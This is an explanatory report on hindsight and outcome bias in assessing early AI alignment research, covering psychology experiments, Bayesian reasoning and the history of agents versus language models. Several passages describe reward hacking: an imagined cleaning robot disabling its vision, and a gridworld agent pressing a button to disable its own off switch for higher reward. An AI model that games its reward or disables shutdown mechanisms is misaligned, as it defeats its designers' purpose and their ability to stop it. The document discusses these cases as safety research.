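# Hindsight bias in judging early AI alignment research

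## Which research is being judged, and what happened after it was chosen?

AI alignment is research on making artificial-intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Between about 2012 and 2018, most technical work in the field dealt with either agents that learn by trial and error or the mathematics of ideal reasoners. The most capable general systems, however, then grew out of programs that learn to predict text, and many people now call the earlier work a mistake. Part of the reason may be hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was.

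Researchers use "aligned" in both a demanding sense and a modest one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, applied it to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a system that does what its user wants, and they added that their model fitted the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and themselves. Success in the modest sense may be little evidence of success in the demanding one.

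The basic difficulty in both is that people can rarely write down everything they want, and a system can satisfy the goal they did write down while defeating its purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it never finds any.

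### Agents, ideal reasoners and language models

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and sends back an action. Traditionally, the environment also returns a reward, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

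*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a typical piece of safety research on such agents from DeepMind, an AI company. It presents a set of small worlds, none larger than ten cells by ten, each of which isolates one safety problem. In the off-switch world, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. One cell in the corridor to the goal has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100, and the agent keeps losing points while frozen. A button off the direct route disables the freezing.

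Suppose, for illustration, that the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour via the button takes 15. An agent that goes straight ends half its episodes with 40 points and half with −100, an average of −30. An agent that presses the button first gets 35 every time. So a competent learner will disable its own off switch, even without any fear of being switched off, because doing so earns more reward on average. Leike and colleagues therefore scored the agents on a second measure, hidden from them, which matched the reward only on uninterrupted episodes and so gave no credit for pressing the button. They designed these toy worlds with very powerful future agents in mind.

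Formal agent theory is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Its practitioners also call it agent foundations, and they call part of it "highly reliable agent design". Much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Researchers work on its problems with pen and paper, without training a system. In one problem, a reasoner knows exactly how a complicated machine works but doesn't have time to work out which of its two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory can't represent this reasoner's uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows everything that follows from its design.

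MIRI researchers studied ideal reasoners that nobody could build because they wanted concepts for understanding general intelligence before generally intelligent machines existed. Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised way to play by searching a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but trees and backtracking explain why a practical chess program works. Muehlhauser (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, compared the work to research on quantum algorithms, which people did long before anyone had a large quantum computer. He was MIRI's executive director, so this is MIRI's own case for the work.

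A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It first learns to predict text and usually goes through further training afterwards. In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. Unlike the agent in the corridor, the model isn't rewarded in this stage for changing anything in the world. It also differs from the ideal reasoner of formal agent theory because it has no written decision rule that someone could check. The same parameters hold what it has learned about the world and determine its next word.

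These are differences in architecture, which here means how people build and train an AI system. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the layout of a network. A researcher in 2015 did not know which architecture would produce the first very capable general AI. This is called paradigm uncertainty, and everyone who chose a research topic in those years faced it, whether or not they gave it much thought.

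### From 2014 to 2026

The two research programmes overlapped in time. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's agenda in 2014, building on papers from 2012 and earlier, and Muehlhauser summarised it for a wider public in March 2015. On the machine-learning side, Amodei and colleagues published their list of problems in June 2016. Christiano and colleagues published their method for teaching agents from human judgements in June 2017, and the gridworlds paper followed that November.

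For this report, the rise of language models starts on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications*. The post announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate without being trained for those tasks, but it did most of them much worse than specialised systems. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Readers at the time could see that the result was surprising, but it was harder to foresee that models like this would be the future of the whole field.

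Larger models soon changed that. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes growth from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in the largest earlier model of the same broad type, and introduces GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Earlier systems typically needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 often needed only a few examples typed into its input, with no change to its parameters. For instance, it could do three-digit arithmetic, or use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing one definition. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on one test of general knowledge, matching or beating systems trained specially for that test under the same conditions. It still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and inference.

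GPT-3 was also unreliable at following instructions, since it was trained to predict the next word of a web page, which is a different task from helping the person typing. In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues described a remedy. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the first model further with reinforcement learning, using the second model's predictions as the reward. Labellers preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the new model had 1.3 billion parameters and the original was more than a hundred times larger. The new models still made things up and failed at simple instructions, though less often.

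That last stage came from the earlier research on agents. Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to earn the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2022 one, and Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the 2017 paper before they worked on GPT-3. These papers did not come from two separate camps, one betting on agents and the other on language models.

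The strongest general systems of late 2026 are still language models at base, but their developers now train them further with reinforcement learning, typically on code and mathematics, and let them act inside software, so the two architectures have partly merged. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four recent language models on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. The models saw the grid and the available actions but no description of the goal. In the off-switch world, one of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, got about the highest possible score on the hidden safety measure. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing cell for an item to collect and walked straight into it. The old test can therefore be run on the new systems, but in this case a good score was not evidence of the safe behaviour that the test's designers had in mind.

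### What people are arguing about

The simplest criticism of the alignment research of 2012 to 2018 is that it assumed a kind of AI that did not come first, and the simplest defence is that nobody could have known. Both arguments need some correction before they are worth debating.

"Assumed" is too strong a word for at least some of these researchers. Amodei and colleagues focused on reinforcement-learning agents and systems that learn from labelled examples, but they wrote that these were "not the only possible paradigms" and that they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. Soares and Fallenstein aimed at problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, and conceded that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant. It would be more accurate to say that these researchers made a bet, though some were more aware of this than others.

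This defence would excuse any choice among unproven technologies, since nobody ever knows for certain which will win. Some ways of dividing money and careers among them are still more sensible than others. Whether this choice was sensible depends largely on how strong the hints were before 2019 and how much effort was left for the alternatives.

A decision can be judged ex ante, by what was known when it was made, or ex post, by how it turned out. For example, a couple own a house worth $400,000 and pay $1,500 a year to insure it against a fire that has, say, a one in 400 chance of destroying it in any given year. Without insurance their average loss would be $1,000 a year, so the insurer expects to come out ahead, but the couple could not afford to replace the house. Thirty years pass without a fire. Ex post, they spent $45,000 and never made a claim, but ex ante the policy was still sensible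 protection. At $50,000 a year it would have been a foolish purchase, even if the house had burned down in the first month and the insurer had paid.

The comparison with insurance is limited because insurers know the odds of a fire from the records of many houses, and nobody had such records for kinds of AI. So an ex ante judgement of early alignment research has to rest on what people wrote at the time, the reasons they gave, and what else they could have done.

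People who argue about this research often run three questions together:

- **Was the choice reasonable?** This is an ex ante question. The later success of language models cannot settle it, although that success may well send people back to look for warnings that researchers at the time ignored.
- **Did the work turn out useful?** This is an ex post question about what later researchers did with the work, and luck counts in full. The method of Christiano and colleagues became useful for language models, though they had presented it as a way to give goals to robots and game-playing agents. Its usefulness does not by itself prove that they chose well in 2017, just as a piece of formal theory that nobody applies today may still have been worth attempting in 2014.
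- **Does its author deserve credit or trust now?** Here the judgement is about a person, and neither of the other answers settles it alone. Credit concerns what the person did, while trust concerns what they are likely to get right next. A funder who is deciding whether to back the same researcher again would want to know how well that researcher argued for the original bet, and also what he or she did on seeing GPT-3.

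## When is it a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome?

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are the two ways that knowing the result can distort people's judgment of an earlier decision. Outcome bias makes people rate the decision as better or worse because of its result, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew.

Suppose a researcher chose in 2014 to work on reinforcement-learning agents, at a time when a well-informed person would have given language models a 10% chance of coming first. A critic with hindsight bias, looking back from 2026, thinks the chance was more like 30% and concludes that the researcher neglected a serious possibility. A critic with outcome bias accepts the 10% figure, and may even agree that agents were the better choice at those odds, but still faults the researcher because language models came first. Documents from 2014 might change the first critic's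 mind, but they wouldn't change the second's, because that critic already has the number right.

### How far knowing the outcome shifts the odds

In the classic experiments on hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975, reprinted 2003). One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

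One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the passage plus a sentence saying which of four possible endings had really happened. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage.

Students who knew no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while students who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won also found their ending more likely, giving it 38.4%, compared with 21.3% from students who knew no ending. So the students could find support in the same few sentences for whatever ending they had in mind, rather than just spotting real signs of a British victory.

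Fischhoff used four events and ran two of them twice, which gave him 24 comparisons. The probability rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Some rises were much larger. The probability of one ending of a near-riot in Atlanta went from 11.2% to 30.6%, a rise about the size of the error in the illustration above.

A rise of this kind need not be a mistake. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won might reasonably conclude that mountain fighters beat regular armies more often than they had thought. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment, in which 80 students learned an ending and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers could be checked, at least on average, against those of students who really hadn't known the ending. The gap between the two groups was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked 94 students to guess how other students,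 who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

The third experiment most closely resembles judging early alignment research, because a critic in 2026 who asks what a sensible person would have expected in 2014 is also guessing what people believed without knowing the outcome.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a scale of one to seven. Students who believed the British had won gave a rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, compared with 4.28 among those who knew no ending and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, the success of language models may make an old paper on predicting text look like an obvious sign of what was coming, but its readers at the time had to pick it out from papers on many other methods,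 any of which might have proved to be the important one.

People also tend to misremember their own predictions once they learn what happened. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. So an AI researcher's memory of what they expected in 2014 is much weaker evidence than something they wrote that year.

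*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), a study of how courts should treat outcomes, cites a review of 122 studies which concluded that hindsight bias occurs under some conditions. Direct repetitions of Fischhoff's work provide weaker support. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.60. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The other two repetitions, from 2024 and 2025, did not find the bias. Its existence therefore has much better support than any particular size, so nobody should correct a critic of alignment research by subtracting a fixed amount such as 10.8 points.

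If a decision depended on a probability threshold, even a moderate shift in the estimated odds can reverse the verdict on it. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) describes a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a city that owned a drawbridge. Debris could collect under the bridge in winter and cause a flood upstream unless the city paid an operator to watch for it. People who played members of a planning committee had to favour hiring the operator if they thought the chance of a flood was above 10%, and fewer than a quarter favoured it. People who played jurors learned that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to apply the same 10% standard, and well over half held the city responsible. Some of the difference may be due to the two groups' different roles.

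### Marking down a good bet because it lost

Hindsight bias changes how likely people think an outcome was, so isolating outcome bias requires holding the odds constant and varying only the result. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, using descriptions of medical decisions and gambles.

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition that stopped him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across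 all the matched pairs of cases, successes scored 0.70 points higher than failures.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

Perhaps some students suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than the description revealed. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler could know nothing beyond the stated odds. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four such pairs of gambles, they rated the choice about ten points higher after a win than after a loss.

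The students also judged the man's choice partly by what would have happened if he had chosen differently. When he took the safe $200, his choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300. This version of the bias could be especially important for early alignment research, because critics often judge people who studied agents by the success of language models, the option those people turned down.

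One explanation is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a stronger argument against operating, even though the risk was 8% all along. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 students to rate the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. When a physician had decided to operate, students gave more weight to the arguments in favour after a success. There was no clear effect when the patient had decided, or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, so shifting attention can only be part of the explanation.

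Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. The researchers preregistered the study, committing publicly to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each participant read only one version of the story, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed.

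| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size, 2023 | Effect size, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effects in the larger study look two to four times as big, but Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. The students in 1988 rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would shrink the difference between the two ratings. The 2023 study also covered only one medical story. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it isn't clear whether success raises people's ratings or failure lowers them.

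More important for the argument, the students of 1988 mostly believed that outcomes should not count, so they were breaking their own rule. Most participants in 2023 thought that outcomes should count, and the average answer was above four on a five-point scale in every version of the story. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they still rated success at 1.71 and failure at 0.96. That is an effect size of 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Aiyer and colleagues confirmed that people judge decisions by results, but most of their participants were applying a rule they accepted, and whether that rule is a bad one needs a separate argument.

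### What reduces the biases

Telling people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Warning people about the bias doesn't help much either.

People show less hindsight bias when they are asked to explain how something else could have happened. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), told people the result of a scientific experiment and asked how they would have explained the opposite result. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hal Arkes and colleagues, in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), found a similar reduction when they asked neuropsychologists to write down a reason for each of several possible diagnoses.

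Trying to think of many alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten thoughts about other outcomes became more biased, while those who listed only two did not. Coming up with ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely.

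A critic of early alignment research could try the same exercise. Before judging the work, the critic would write a page on how agents trained in games and simulations might have become the first very capable general systems, drawing only on papers from before 2019. This would remind the critic that another outcome was possible, but a fluent writer can produce a plausible history of almost anything, so the critic would still need evidence of how likely that outcome was.

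Considering the decider's reasons before the result seems to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), who weakened the bias by drawing attention to the deciders' intentions before asking for a rating. Courts can go further and split a trial, so that jurors rule on a defendant's conduct before they hear about the harm. Nobody can do that for early alignment research, because anyone who knows enough to judge a research agenda from 2014 also knows which AI systems came to dominate.

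Anyone judging a decision should also consider what options the decision-maker had. Li and Hsee, in *Blaming the Strawless Brickmaker*, argue that a fair assessment of people who select things, such as staff who hire or editors who accept manuscripts, has to consider the constraints on them as well as the results. An alignment researcher in 2014 was fairly severely constrained in what they could study, because GPT-3 did not exist until 2020.

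### When the outcome is evidence

A sensible judge still takes the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey distinguished between what only the decider knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. To show a bias, their experiments left out anything that only the decider knew. Outside a laboratory, judges rarely know everything the decider knew.

The psychologists Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, disagreed with other researchers who had treated any judgement by outcomes as an error. They argued that an outcome can be a valid though imperfect sign of a decision's quality when the decider has, or ought to have, more information than the judge. If a surgeon's patient dies and an observer knows nothing else, it is reasonable for the observer to suspect the surgeon's judgement a little more than before, because the patient's notes may have contained warning signs that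 the surgeon could read and the observer could not.

Wittlin gives an example from an American court case, *Sherrod v. Berry*. A police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and later testified that the driver had moved as if to draw a weapon. The driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that this was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it was relevant to whether the officer's account was true, since other witnesses disputed the movement he described. An unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun. The majority's view would have been hard to fault if an undisputed film had shown everything the officer saw. Without one, the outcome was some evidence of what he saw.

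According to Sanchirico, it is rational to use an outcome to judge what someone else knew, or should have known, if that person may have been in a position to know the odds and cannot or will not now reveal everything they knew.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, disputed this defence, replying that Hershey and Baron were relying on a probabilistic version of a familiar fallacy: bad decisions lead to bad outcomes, this outcome was bad, so the decision was bad. The argument fails as a proof because good decisions can also end badly. But a bad outcome can still be evidence. If bad decisions end badly more often than good ones do, a bad outcome should raise the suspicion of a bad decision, though perhaps only by a tiny amount.

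Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose a forecaster tried to pick which of several technologies would win, and missed. Before the miss, a judge thought it 50% likely that this was a good forecaster. The probability that someone is good and also misses can be calculated in two ways. One is to multiply the probability of being good by the probability that a good forecaster misses. The other is to multiply the probability of a miss by the probability that someone who missed is good. Since these products must be equal, dividing by the probability of a miss gives

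$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good}) + P(\text{miss} \mid \text{poor})\,P(\text{poor})}$$

The denominator is the total probability of a miss, by good and poor forecasters together.

Now take a hard question, on which good forecasters pick the winner 30% of the time and poor ones 20%. The miss rates are 70% and 80%, so the judge's figure becomes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.40), or about 47%. On an easier question, good forecasters might pick the winner 90% of the time and poor ones 50%. The same miss would then bring the figure down to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. It may be easier to see with 100 forecasters of each kind:

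| | Hard question | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecasters who miss | 70 | 10 |
| Poor forecasters who miss | 80 | 50 |
| Good forecasters as a share of all who miss | 70 of 150 (47%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Good forecasters as a share of all who pick the winner | 30 of 50 (60%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

A miss is stronger evidence of poor skill when the answer was easier to know in advance. Most good forecasters also miss the hard question, so missing it is only weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. It would take about 12 separate misses on equally hard questions to lower the judge's opinion as much as one miss on the easier question. If skill made no difference, good and poor forecasters would miss equally often, and the judge should still see a 50% chance that the forecaster is good.

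On the hard question, in the bottom row, picking the winner raises the judge's figure by ten points, while failing to pick it lowers the figure by only about three. So a judge can consistently think somewhat better of the few people who expected language models to win without thinking much worse of those who did not.

Hindsight bias returns here because the judge has to supply the miss rates. A judge who already knows which architecture won will tend to think that any good forecaster would have predicted it, and may use the rates for the easier question when the question was really hard. The judge would then get 17% instead of the correct 47%, with no error in the arithmetic, and might sincerely believe they had allowed for luck. Before doing the calculation, the judge therefore has to establish from documents of the time how knowable the architecture was.

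The calculation also assumes that the judge has only the outcome to go on. But many alignment researchers published their reasons, so Sanchirico's second condition, that the decider can't or won't reveal what he or she knew, is only partly met. The more of their reasoning a researcher published, the less a judge can learn from the outcome. Published agendas leave out some things, such as private doubts and options the researcher never seriously considered, and the outcome is still weak evidence about those.

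Researchers may also choose a topic for reasons other than how likely they think it is to lead to general AI. A researcher could think language models were the most likely route and still work on agents, for example because agents seemed more dangerous or because few other people were studying them. The success of language models wouldn't show that this researcher had predicted wrongly.

An outcome can be a good reason to decide differently next time without being a reason to condemn the earlier decision. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of cards whose proportion of red cards is unknown. The player learns something about the deck from each draw and should use it in the next bet, but has to make the first bet before seeing any cards. Similarly, GPT-3 was a strong reason to move some alignment research towards language models in 2020. Someone who ignored it then is open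 to criticism for doing so, but nobody could have made that criticism in 2014, before GPT-3 existed.

### Moral luck

So far the outcome has mattered only as evidence of how well a person decided. Some philosophers think it can matter in its own right. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel argued for this in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*.

Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live on a Pacific island where he believes he can become a great artist. He can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams claimed that only success could justify the choice, so the painter has no justification until the paintings exist, and none at all if he fails. Even if he succeeds, he might not have a justification that his family would have to accept.

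Williams thought that only some kinds of bad luck would count against the painter. An injury on the journey that stopped him from ever painting again would end the project without showing whether he was right to attempt it. But if he reached the island and painted badly, his failure would show that he had been wrong about himself.

This distinction is useful for research, but it doesn't settle the case of alignment. If agents had come first and the research on them had proved useless, that would be like painting badly. Instead, another kind of AI came first, which is arguably more like the injury, because the work was never tried in the situation it was intended for. A critic could answer that choosing the right kind of AI to study was part of the job, which would make this a failure of the project itself.

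Nagel began with the principle that nobody should be blamed for what is outside their control. Most people accept this when they hear it, but he pointed out that they often break it. If two drivers are equally careless, and a child runs in front of one and dies while the other gets home without incident, most people blame the first driver far more, although the drivers differed only in where a child happened to be. Nagel thought the same was true of major decisions made under uncertainty. If the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and harsher rule, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what their compatriots suffered, however noble the attempt. He did not offer a solution. He thought the principle and people's habit of breaking it both have deep roots in how people think about responsibility.

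A common reply is that luck affects what people have reason to regret, but not whether they decided rationally. Williams himself described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than a bystander would, and people would think it strange if he didn't, but that doesn't mean he drove badly. Similarly, the painter's decision to leave was reasonable if he had good evidence of his talent at the time and reckless if he had none, whether or not he later succeeded.

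Evidence may also explain part of Nagel's puzzle. Norvin Richards, in *Luck and Desert* (1986), argued that people rarely know exactly how careless a driver was, and that an accident helps reveal it. People make the same inference from a missed forecast. If both drives were filmed and looked identical, this reason for blaming one driver more would disappear.

Williams could answer that the reply misses his point, since nobody can assess the painter's choice beforehand. He may be right about a few artists. Research choices are different, because researchers in 2014 could give reasons for them, colleagues could dispute those reasons, and a funder could ask what else the money would buy. Someone who worked for six years on a theory that nobody now uses may well regret those years, but regret alone doesn't make starting the work a mistake.

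## What could be known between 2012 and 2018 about which kind of AI would come first?

Nobody in 2012 asked AI researchers whether agents or language models would come first. The nearest substitute is a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran between November 2012 and May 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. Their main question was when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Before giving dates, respondents saw a list of 17 answers and chose any number of research approaches that might contribute most to such machines.

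| Answer | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Methods still completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

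An integrated cognitive architecture is a program that joins separate parts for memory, reasoning and perception, usually based on a theory of the human mind. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain in software.

The full list had no entry for reinforcement learning or language modelling, so the poll can't show which of them people favoured. Neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware were on the list, and GPT-3 later depended on all three. But someone who expected game-playing agents to lead to general AI could have chosen the same three.

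The percentages for the full list add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five answers. The 39.6% for neural networks is the share of respondents who thought neural networks might be among the main contributors, not the odds that they would be.

The sample was lopsided too. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from the 100 most cited authors in AI. Among the conference-goers, 46% ticked whole brain emulation, while none of the most cited authors did, although the groups did not differ significantly on the other approaches. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet only seven answered "never" when asked for the year by which such machines would be 50% likely. Perhaps some who ticked that option meant that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom thought the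 particular options were "not of much significance", and wanted to gauge opinion rather than obtain reliable forecasts.

The poll is still decent evidence that there was no favourite. No approach was chosen by half the respondents, and about a third expected an important contribution from an approach nobody had invented yet.

A symposium in November 2013 partly fills the gap on reinforcement learning. AAAI, a large scientific society for AI, published its papers as *How should intelligence be abstracted in AI research* (2013), with the subtitle "MDPs, symbolic representations, artificial neural networks, or ?" An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical description of the setting in which a reinforcement-learning agent acts. In the *Preface*, Risi and Lehman also listed reinforcement learning, evolutionary computation and statistical machine learning among the processes that might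 produce intelligence. They did not name language modelling, though statistical machine learning would have covered it.

They added that most researchers choose the subfield they think most likely to lead to AI. Expert opinion from this period is therefore hard to use, because a survey of specialists partly reflects how many people work in each specialty. *An Anarchy of Methods* (2014), the article that came out of the symposium, observes that researchers often engage only with their own area, which makes their opinions even harder to use.

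### 2012 to 2015: Atari games and the first pretrained text models

The strongest early result for reinforcement learning came in December 2013, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven Atari games (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The network received only the screen's pixels, the changes in score, the available actions and a signal when a game ended.

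The network learned to estimate the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. If $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the situation that follows, the correct values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

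Here $\gamma$ is a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and moving left earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 10 points, then moving left is worth 9.9. The agent starts with poor estimates. After each move, it compares its estimate for that move with the reward it got plus its discounted estimate for the next position, and it adjusts the network to shrink the difference. These adjustments spread information about a reward back to the moves that led to it.

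The agent beat all previous learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The researchers trained a separate network for each game but kept the network design and settings the same. This was probably the most important part of the result for anyone interested in general AI, since one method had produced several different skills without anyone programming in knowledge of the games. Mnih and colleagues claimed to have the first deep-learning system that learned to control an agent directly from such rich sensory input. They did not claim in the paper to have found a route to general AI, though that was DeepMind's stated aim. Google bought the company a month later.

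A well-informed reader in 2013 also had reason to be cautious, because the Atari result could have been another success that was hard to repeat elsewhere. Two decades earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. People had less success with the same method in chess, Go and checkers, and Mnih and colleagues recalled that many came to believe it worked only because of something special about backgammon.

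Text prediction had an older argument behind it. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing human knowledge well requires something like intelligence. The argument depends on a link between compression and prediction. A program that predicts each character before reading it can store a text of characters $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in about

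$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the character that actually came next. Take the text "The capital of France is Par". A program that is 99% sure the next letter is "i" needs about 0.01 bits to store it. A program that gives 27 characters equal chances needs about 4.8 bits. Knowing some geography makes the file shorter, and so does knowing grammar, arithmetic or what people usually say when they are angry. The training of a language model minimises this same quantity.

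So by 2006 there was a respectable argument that perfect text prediction would require broad intelligence. Someone could accept this argument without believing that training a predictor was the easiest way to achieve that intelligence. They might think researchers would have to build the intelligence first, by other means. The contest results were not very encouraging either, since the winning file shrank by only about a tenth between the first award in 2006 and the one in 2017. The rules counted the decompression program towards the total size, which ruled out very large networks. GPT-2's parameters would take up about six gigabytes at four bytes each, some 60 times the size of the original file.

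Direct experimental evidence was available by November 2015. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) tested whether networks classify text better after first learning from unlabelled text. They tried two kinds of this early training, now called pretraining. One was ordinary language modelling, and the other was autoencoding, where the network reads a whole passage and then has to reproduce it.

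| Error rate | No pretraining | Language modelling | Autoencoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 13.5% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups emails | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

(For language modelling on IMDB, Dai and Le give 7.64% in their table of results and 8.98% in their text.)

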